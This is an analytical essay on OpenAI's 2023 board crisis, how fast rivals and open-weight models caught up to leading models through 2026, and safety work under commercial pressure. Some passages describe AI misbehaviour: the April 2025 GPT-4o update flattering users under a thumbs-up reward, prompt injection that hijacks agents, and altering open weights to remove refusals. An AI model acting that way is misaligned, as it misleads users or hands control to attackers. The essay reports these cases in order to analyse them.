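Katharina Pistor, a professor at Columbia Law School, saw the outcome as part of an old pattern, arguing in *In AI, capital wins again* (The Jordan Times, 2023) that ethical rules, clever corporate structures and principled directors can't restrain people who stand to gain wealth and power. Microsoft could get most of what it wanted by hiring OpenAI's staff, despite the company's seemingly strong structure, because it cared less about dividends than about OpenAI's products and the people who made them. She expected Microsoft to be "calling the shots" from then on.

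Pistor's other examples come from finance. In 2022 Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock, predicted a great shift towards sustainable investment, but he soon retreated from it. Governments let banks create most of the world's money and bail them out in a crisis, but are afraid to restrain them in case the money goes abroad. She concluded that if states can't control capital, a handful of well-meaning directors had no chance of doing so.

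The comparison with banks is good because a bank that can move its money abroad has the same advantage over a government as OpenAI's staff had over the board. BlackRock is a weaker parallel because nobody had the legal power to hold Fink to his prediction. Pistor wrote that capital "usually" wins, but she gave only cases in which it did. She also treated Microsoft as the main winner, though employees forced the directors to back down. Their shares made them capital too, in a sense, but unlike the outside investors, they could also stop work.

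The other explanation is that the directors lost because they handled the dismissal badly. Swisher called them a "clod of a board". The AI researcher and critic Marcus rejected that view in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, because he thought later evidence had supported their complaints about Altman. Both could be right, because a board can have good reasons and still act clumsily. The directors had talked for weeks without a leak, and executives had brought them complaints. Yet when the directors dismissed Altman on Friday, they had no detailed explanation, no statements from those executives, and no interim chief executive who would support them in public. They couldn't persuade even Murati, who shared many of their concerns.

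Toner has said the directors needed secrecy because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them if he had known. That is a fair reason for telling almost nobody before the vote, but it doesn't explain their silence afterwards. She also thinks the staff faced a false choice between Altman returning on his own terms and OpenAI ceasing to exist. The directors did not challenge that story for four days. In a deposition, Toner said Murati had been waiting to see which side would win, without realising that she could decide the outcome. If Murati and Sutskever had told the staff on Friday night what they later told the court, fewer people might have signed.

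Murati disagrees, and said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have broken up if she hadn't moved quickly to restore order. Even with a better explanation, the share sale would have been at risk and Microsoft would have been hiring. A well-prepared board might have divided the staff and kept a smaller company going. Nobody knows whether that company could have paid for its next model or would have been more careful.

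A case from November 2026 suggests that the form of ownership wasn't decisive. Nvidia, the chip designer, is an ordinary corporation, yet its board also seems to have lost to a famous founder. On 12 November it announced, without giving a reason, that its founder, Jensen Huang, had resigned as chief executive. He soon returned. Mint's *Why Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia should make Anthropic sit up* treated his departure as a dismissal and argued that Nvidia's directors had lost their credibility as quickly as OpenAI's had. It also hinted that Huang's loyalty to President Trump had helped him, so the pressure on Nvidia's board may have been quite different.

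Control by a nonprofit is not always so fragile. Aspan cites Felix Salmon of Axios, who pointed to the drug company Novo Nordisk and the clothing company Patagonia, where nonprofits are funded by the profits of a business they own. Salmon thought OpenAI was different because its nonprofit and its business had different goals. Novo Nordisk's parent foundation gains when the company sells more medicine, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit might have to tell its company not to sell its best product. The directors did not test that power in November 2023. They dismissed the chief executive instead, and it may be harder to remove a chief executive with 700 supporters than to delay a model.

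Toner still thinks the board was right to dismiss Altman. The day after the November 2026 congressional elections, she told The Verge's Decoder podcast that she would "of course" vote the same way again, and that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She said her position on whether Altman can be trusted was clear, but she thought we are in a bad way if our hopes for the future depend on any one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures that give more people a say. OpenAI had an unusual structure of that kind in 2023, but it gave no say to the employees, who ended up deciding the outcome.

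## 2019 to 2025: how models spread from one developer to many

Even if OpenAI's board had won in November 2023, it could have held back only OpenAI's models, and other developers were catching up. Between 2019 and 2025, open-weight models took between four months and two years to match OpenAI's best models. In another case, somebody copied a company's model within a week.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

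In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short opening with several plausible paragraphs. It withheld the full version, citing "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology" (quoted in ADTmag, *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model*, 2019). OpenAI published a paper and a small version with 124 million weights, then released larger versions in stages while it looked for misuse, reaching 774 million weights by August. It planned to publish the full model, with about 1.5 billion weights, a few months later, but said that misuse or a partner's findings could change the plan.

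Other people were already copying GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said in June that he had trained his own version and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, and argued that researchers should practise restraint before the stakes got higher. On 22 August, two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy. They had used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and reasoned that releasing the model did little harm because others could easily do the same.

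OpenAI released the full model on 5 November. It acknowledged that larger language models had come out since August, but it had kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete example of a staged release. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) was by then jokingly calling GPT-2 "spooky". OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, so it is hard to say whether the delay protected anyone. But the episode shows the weakness of voluntary restraint, since Leahy's decision to hold back made no difference once somebody else with $50,000 of computing went ahead two months later.

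GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, stayed ahead of open models for much longer. Meta released OPT-175B, a model of the same size, 23 months later, but only to researchers who applied. An international group of researchers trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer and released it in July 2022 for anyone to download. The Israeli company AI21 Labs was already selling access to a closed model of about GPT-3's size by August 2021.

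The two-year wait was probably because training a model like GPT-3 cost millions of dollars and few organisations thought it worth the money before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Secrecy doesn't explain the wait, since OpenAI had published a long paper on GPT-3. The followers didn't wait for training to get cheaper either. OPT-175B and BLOOM both took slightly more computation than GPT-3, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

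### LLaMA, GPT-4 and DeepSeek

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models. Meta reported that the version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on most tests. Only researchers could apply for a copy, but about a week later somebody posted the files on the forum 4chan for anyone to download. By mid-March a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop, and a Stanford group had turned it into a chatbot for under $600 by training it on 52,000 examples generated by one of OpenAI's models.

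Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already downloaded them. In July it released the next version, Llama 2, for commercial use. The leak shows how quickly a model can spread once a developer gives the weights to many outsiders, but not how quickly a rival could build a similar one, since people could download the model instead of building their own.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was much harder to match. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained it with about 68 times as much computation as GPT-3. Some time after November 2023, a guest told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, that no open model came close to GPT-4 and that the gap was widening. Closed rivals caught up first. Google opened Gemini Ultra to the public in February 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B followed in July 2024, sixteen months after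 GPT-4.

By June 2025, about a dozen developers had trained more than 30 known models using at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations each, about half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Most developers don't publish these figures, so outsiders estimate them from what is known about the hardware and the model.

Developers also came to need less computation to match GPT-4. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 scored 133 on Epoch's overall measure of capability, against 126 for the original GPT-4, and took less than a sixth of the computation to train.

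DeepSeek used V3 to build R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. OpenAI had previewed the first such model, o1, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper explaining its methods on 20 January 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 at 130 days behind the first closed model with the same score. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many of its chips.

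Much of the excitement was about DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for the cost of training V3. It covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. American security agencies said in September 2026 that the figure was also misleading because it omitted the cost of data that DeepSeek had taken from American models (SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*). Even so, Epoch estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the computation used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

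A model may also score well on tests before it is much use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, and that it took until the summer of 2026 for open models to become capable of much of the coding that had made Anthropic rich. "Nobody" is surely too strong, but it is easier for a model to match another on tests than to replace it in real work.

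| Model and date | What matched it | Lag | How it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (full version), February 2019 | Gokaslan and Cohen's copy, August 2019 | 6 months | Independent training from a published method |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 (researchers only) | 23 months | Independent training by a large company |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | BLOOM, July 2022 | 25 months | Independent training with public funds |
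| LLaMA, February 2023 | The same model, March 2023 | 1 week | Leak |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months | Independent training by a large company |
| o1 (preview), September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | Independent training, perhaps with data from American models |

Each lag ends with the release of an open-weight model, except that Meta restricted access to OPT-175B. Six rows are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a new model does not always spread everywhere within weeks, and that no developer could have kept any of these capabilities to itself for long.

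### How the knowledge and the models get out

When researchers publish their methods, other developers don't have to rediscover them. Google described the transformer, the design behind all of these models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built GPT on it. Even an announcement without a method can help rivals, because they learn that something is possible and invest in it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little about it was public. Several labs likewise released models similar to o1 within months of its release.

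When staff leave a lab, they take with them knowledge that its papers leave out. Two of the researchers behind LLaMA left Meta in 2023 and co-founded Mistral, a French company that released its first open-weight model that September. But staff moves also help the leading labs. Epoch found that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earned about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, so talented people have a good reason to move to the richest labs.

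Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The follower doesn't need the leader's weights, only a large number of its answers. Results from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into smaller models, show what this can and can't transfer:

| Model | Active weights | Mathematics problems (MATH) | Hard science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
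| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score in mathematics but less than half of its score in science, so distillation seems to work best for narrow skills. Epoch roughly guesses that distillation could compensate for a developer having several times less computation across a broad range of tasks, but probably not ten times less. A developer trying to catch up still has to do much of its own trial-and-error training to build a good reasoning model.

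American companies and officials say Chinese labs have distilled American models on a large scale. OpenAI and Anthropic accused firms including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax early in 2026, and the White House took up the complaint that April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic said it had traced more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies in a joint advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

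Several Chinese labs deny depending on distillation, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. Mozilla described the agencies' claim about one Moonshot model, Kimi K3, as "asserted, and unshown". Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) notes that American labs have asked Washington to regulate distillation. Regulation could protect them from cheaper competitors, so they have a commercial interest in the accusations. Distillation may well have taken place, but how much it shortened the lag is much less certain.

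Publicly known leaks of model weights have been rarer. In January 2024, ten months after the LLaMA leak, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a model that Mistral had meant to keep closed.

### The commercial reasons for spreading a model

A lab that sells access to its best model lets competitors distil it. The lab could restrict the model to its own staor a few trusted customers, but it would lose most of the income. Labs depend on sales to pay for computing, so commercial pressure leads even those that complain about distillation to keep selling access.

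Other companies give their weights away. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay in favour of open models. He argued that they were safer because more people could examine them, but he also pointed out that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business. Meta makes its money from advertising, so giving away a good model cost it little in lost sales. The free model also made it harder for OpenAI and Google to charge high prices for theirs.

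Companies keep a policy of open or closed release only while it suits them, and a change of policy affects only future models. After DeepSeek released R1, the Chinese company Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Meta, which had released open models, was preparing a closed one by April 2026, though it promised to release an open version eventually.

A company that releases its weights also gives up control over its safeguards, because users can alter the weights so that the model stops refusing dangerous requests. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models labeled with the term for this alteration on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, nevertheless urged policymakers not to ban open weights, partly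 because people who defend computer systems need capable models too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic disputed their claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones, so both sides had a business interest in their positions.

Releasing weights brings in little money directly. Mozilla estimated in July 2026 that open models accounted for about a third of use but only 4 per cent of revenue. Their developers must hope to gain in other ways, such as by selling related services. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that Moonshot and Mistral both released weights with finance customers in mind.

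### Why training gets cheaper and leaders stay ahead

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today. If better methods triple training efficiency every year, the cost after two years is $100 million divided by 3², or about $11 million. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the cost falls to about $3 million.

| Years later | Cost if efficiency triples yearly | Cost if it improves sixfold yearly |
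|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $17 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $2.8 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $0.5 million |

Comparing GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3 gives a rough check on these rates. V3 came 21 months later and took 6.4 times less computation to train, or almost a threefold improvement a year. The true rate was a little higher because V3 was also the better model, though some of the gain may have come from distillation. The price of using models has fallen at a similar rate. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the price of the cheapest GPT-4-class model fell about 60-fold in 45 months, which is also close to threefold a year.

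These sums cover only the final training run, but a newcomer also has to pay staff and run experiments. Epoch found that MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, still spent much more on experiments than on final runs in 2025, so copying had not eliminated that cost.

The leader also benefits from better methods, and it can spend more each year. Suppose a leader trains a model with 100 units of useful computation, counting both the hardware and the efficiency of the methods, and a follower has 10. If efficiency and both budgets triple each year, useful computation grows ninefold. The leader has 900 units after one year and 8,100 after two, while the follower has 90 and then 810. The follower passes the leader's first model after about twelve and a half months, but it still has only a tenth of the leader's current computation.

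Whether the follower's level or its gap with the leader matters depends on the danger. If the worry is that a model can help an amateur make a particular virus, the world becomes more dangerous once the follower has 100 units, however far ahead the leader is by then. In a contest between attackers and defenders, the gap matters because the defenders may be able to use the leader's model.

In this example, a tenfold gap in computation produces a lag of about a year. Real gaps in spending are at least that large. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet open models in 2026 were only about four months behind on Epoch's measure, which corresponds to about a twofold gap if computation grows ninefold a year. If these assumptions are roughly right, either followers made up the remaining factor of five through distillation, copied ideas and more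 efficient use of computation, or their test scores overstate their models' abilities.

### Measuring the lag in 2026

Epoch's most recent general estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months.

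The size of the lag depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. A model's score is uncertain because it depends on which tests Epoch happens to have, so Epoch repeatedly resamples the test results and recalculates the scores. An open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. If it must instead have the higher score, the lag becomes six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so Kimi was at least five months behind by the stricter standard.

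Epoch AI gives two reasons why even its figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which suggests that their developers tune them to the public tests, and the leading companies don't always release their best models. An earlier Epoch estimate put the average lag at three months from January 2023 to October 2025, much shorter than the sixteen months an open model took to match GPT-4. The estimate's lenient test of what counts as catching up probably explains much of the difference.

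Using a different method, Mozilla's September 2026 report estimated that open models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months. It used data from METR, a research nonprofit that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones. Mozilla calculated that closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, and at that rate a 1.74-fold increase takes 4.4 months. If the doubling time were shorter, the same gap would mean a shorter lag.

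Mozilla advocates open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Its 4.4-month estimate still deserves some trust, because it is close to Epoch's and Mozilla explains how it was calculated. Mozilla's July announcement that open models were "no longer playing catch-up" deserves less trust, because in its own September report DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 per cent on a test of finding facts scattered through very long texts, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent.

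The lag also changes from week to week. On Raschka's measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag varies by subject too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking tasks.

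### What slows the spread

Access to chips is the main physical obstacle to the spread of models. Export controls have left Chinese labs with fewer advanced chips than they want, although some have smuggled chips in or rented computing power in other Asian countries. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting in late 2026, after a scandal involving Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed. Zhipu reportedly delayed its next models as a result.

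Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind if labs also succeed in stopping distillation. That projection is based on a few weeks of news, but its size is about right for the delay chip controls can cause. If a new rule cuts a lab's computing power to a third and efficiency triples yearly, the lab needs an extra year to reach any given level of capability, or less if it can still add chips. The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to develop substitutes, and DeepSeek is moving its work to Huawei chips.

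Secrecy also slows rivals, and in this respect commercial pressure helps containment. In 2015, when OpenAI was a charity, it promised to encourage its researchers to publish. By the time it released GPT-4, it was operating as a business, and it disclosed neither the model's size nor how it was trained, citing both competition and safety. It later hid most of o1's written reasoning from users, partly for competitive advantage, which left less for others to distil. A lab that wants to protect its profits will often keep the same secrets as one that wants to contain a dangerous capability, but it will also want to sell access when that is profitable.

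Someone who downloads a large open model may still be unable to run it. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the model needs at least eight of Nvidia's most expensive processors. The best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leading model on the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below. A company or a government can rent the machines, so this mostly limits individuals and small groups, and not for very long. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from at most a year earlier.

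## 2024 and 2025: safety work at companies under commercial pressure

A lead of a few months makes a model safer only if the leading lab spends some of that time on safety work. In 2024 and 2025, several people who did this work at OpenAI complained that the company put products ahead of safety. There is more evidence about OpenAI than about its rivals, partly because so many of its safety staff left and spoke publicly.

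### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Developers mostly train models to behave well by having people judge their answers, but this stops working once a model is too capable for people to tell its good answers from its bad ones. The team planned to build an AI about as good as a human researcher and give it a lot of computing power to work on the problem. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this effort.

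The promise was less generous than it sounds. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023, used them in the first year, and tripled its supply every year after that. It would use 4,000 units over the four years (100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700), and the promise would cover 20 of them, or 0.5 per cent.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six sources who said the team never came close to receiving its 20 per cent. The team received a much smaller share through the ordinary quarterly budget, and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra processors. One source said nobody had told the team whether the computing power would come in equal amounts each year or nearly all in the fourth year. If nearly all of it was due in the fourth year, OpenAI still had three years to provide it when it disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024.

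Sutskever and Leike resigned that week. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024) that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. Altman and Brockman thanked him and agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They put more weight on rigorous testing of models under development than on theories about future ones.

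OpenAI later told five US senators that it still stood by the 20 per cent commitment, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Altman wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that the computing was for "safety efforts across the entire company". He was partly right, because OpenAI expected many teams to contribute when it announced the commitment. But OpenAI had reserved the computing for controlling superintelligent AI, and described work on the safety of current models as additional. Counting all safety work made the promise much easier to keep.

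Whether commercial pressure caused the shortage is less clear. One of Kahn's sources said the team had been short of processors from the start, while five others said the shortage got worse after the board's defeat in November 2023. Sutskever had stopped working at OpenAI by then, and nobody else on the team had enough influence to win an argument over processors. Staff at a charity can also lose such arguments, without any commercial pressure. The executive who relayed the refusals ran research, so some of the processors may have gone to training the next model rather than to serving customers.

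More people left over the following months. Fortune (2024) named eight other departing researchers, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, estimated that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety had left. Rosie Campbell left after OpenAI dissolved her team, which studied how to prepare for AGI. She testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI had become more focused on products during her time there, and that its mission would be difficult to achieve without work like her team's (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). On cross-examination, she agreed that commercial products needed huge amounts of computing, but said the mission did not necessarily need it.

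### Exit agreements

Until May 2024, former OpenAI staff had said very little in public because, as Kelsey Piper of Vox found, departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or even mention that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her finding that in two cases they had only seven days to decide. When one man refused and went to a lawyer, OpenAI warned him that it could stop him from selling his equity. Kokotajlo refused to sign even though his equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

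Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, admitted that it dated from 2019 and said his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. But Hasnain cites Vox's discovery of a letter, signed by Kwon, that told a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep the equity. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed company documents in April 2023 that cast doubt on his denial. His signature doesn't prove that he knew about the provision, because chief executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read.

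Within days OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the ban on criticism. Its spokesperson told CNBC, in a report republished by NBC Los Angeles, that the company was "incredibly sorry" for changing the language so late. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, told a court that Altman had lied to staff about the agreements. Markov also called the Charter a "smoke screen" for recruiting idealists. He worked for a competitor, but he told Goldman (2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*) that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and he would lose money if Musk won.

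This is the complaint about OpenAI most directly connected to its commercial structure. The threat worked only because employees had equity to lose, and OpenAI first offered equity in 2019. Because of the threat, former staff's silence before May 2024 is not evidence that they were happy with the company's safety work. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that it too had put bans on criticism in some severance agreements, and said it was removing them.

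### Less time for testing

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged the launch was stressful for its staff. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed the five senators' letter as a response to these claims.

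The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine a new model, while a tester of GPT-4 had six months. Someone testing o3 before its release said OpenAI was rushing because demand for the model was greater, and called the haste reckless. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered that automation had made the tests faster and that the company had struck a good balance. METR, which tested o3 before its release, wrote that it had relatively little time and used only simple methods.

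The number of days spent testing is a crude measure, because a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight. But some tests are slower. For example, to find out how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers may need to train a special version that doesn't refuse. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only in a limited way, with an older model. If so, faster computers don't fully explain the shorter testing times.

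Google, under similar pressure, released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but published no safety report for about three weeks. It described the release as experimental and said it had tested the model internally. Both companies released models in a hurry, even though Google has ordinary shareholders and OpenAI was still controlled by a nonprofit.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

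On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users found that it praised almost anything they said. Some posted screenshots of it applauding terrible business ideas or a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. On 2 May it published an unusually frank account of what had gone wrong.

OpenAI adjusts a model by giving its answers to many questions numerical rewards, which makes it more likely to produce the kinds of answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on whether ChatGPT users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

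This can happen even if nobody at the company wants a flattering model, as an example with invented numbers shows. An honest answer scores 10 on the main reward and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 8 and 9. The honest answer wins on the main reward alone. If both rewards count equally, the flattering answer wins with an average of 8.5 to 7.5. It wins whenever users' ratings make up more than a third of the total weight.

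OpenAI also had a chance to catch the problem before launch. Its standard tests looked good, and a trial with a small share of users suggested they liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It launched because users seemed pleased, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In November of that year, the New York Times reported that users in the trial had also been more likely to return to the new version every day.

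This is the clearest case of a company following a commercial measure over a warning, and most of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI also fixed the fault quickly. It had a strong reason to, because users could see the fault and mocked it in public. Users don't always demand the same thing, though. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many complained that the new model was cold, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

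### Safeguards that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which tests and safeguards a dangerous model needs. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It also promised that any adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that its safeguards would remain stronger than the other developer's.

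Anthropic's policy had contained a similar clause since at least October 2024. If a competitor was about to create a serious risk without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would then add little to the danger. If it did, it would also have to admit how dangerous the situation was and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that some of its precautions would protect society only if every relevant developer adopted them.

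These clauses put the replaceability argument into company policy, and the argument is sometimes right. Suppose one unprotected model on the market creates a 10 per cent chance of a serious attack in the next year, and a second adds only one percentage point. Once both models are out, either company can truthfully say that restoring its own safeguards would reduce the risk by only one point. Both would have to restore their safeguards to remove the other ten. A clause written to respond to a rival's lapse could therefore prolong that lapse.

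The conditions in OpenAI's version help, especially the duty to announce a change, because outsiders could then challenge it. No company had publicly used such a clause by the end of 2025. Anthropic loosened its policy further in 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, had found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments.

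### When safety sells

The training method that went wrong in GPT-4o had earlier made models safer and easier to sell. Leike and other safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it in 2017 to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI applied it to GPT-3. People wrote examples of good answers and ranked several of the model's attempts at the same request. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, then used its predictions as the reward for training GPT-3.

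The resulting model, InstructGPT, invented information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a text. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI made InstructGPT its standard product for developers and later used a similar method to build ChatGPT, so Leike's safety research helped create one of the "shiny products" he later complained about.

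Business customers also pay for some kinds of safety directly. A company that lets an AI agent read its email worries about prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a message or web page to take control of the agent. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it advertised the model as harder to trick in this way than any other frontier model. Embarrassing mistakes can also be expensive. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in one day in February 2023, after an advertisement showed its chatbot making a factual error about a telescope.

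Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful lab, increased its annualized revenue from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August. This is good evidence that a reputation for safety needn't put customers off, but weaker evidence that it attracts them, because much of the growth came from programmers, who could see for themselves that Claude wrote good code. Some critics also deny that Anthropic deserves the reputation. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), published by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, accuses the company of racing to build the technology it warns about.

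A better test is whether a company pays for precautions that its customers don't want. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger filters to Claude Opus 4 to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it hadn't established that it was. Earlier that year Anthropic's researchers had reported that a version of these filters increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7 per cent, which doesn't benefit a customer who uses the model for programming. In July OpenAI also added safeguards against biological misuse to its ChatGPT agent. Anthropic's filters may still have been good business if they made a scandal or strict regulation less likely, but both companies had commercial reasons to leave such precautions out.

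### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute regularly grades AI companies on safety. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven researchers and governance experts assessed nine companies using public information and the companies' survey answers. They looked at 37 indicators in six areas, such as how a company tests for dangerous abilities and how much it discloses. Scores follow the American school scale, from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A. "Existential safety" covers preparations for controlling AI that could match or surpass people.

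| Company | Ownership in mid-2026 | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with outside investors | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit | C | 2.28 | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a listed company | C | 2.01 | D | B- |
| Meta | Listed company controlled by its founder | D+ | 1.32 | F | D+ |
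| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Listed company | D- | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of Alibaba, a listed company | D- | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which Musk controls | F | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Private company controlled by its founder | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | Private company with outside investors | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

The two public benefit corporations come first, but this is weak evidence that their legal form makes them safer. Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary listed company, is only 0.27 points behind OpenAI and more than a full point ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which also belongs to one. OpenAI also has powerful investors, including Microsoft, whose stake Senator Elizabeth Warren put at roughly 27 per cent. DeepSeek is free from stock market investors, but that does not seem to help it.

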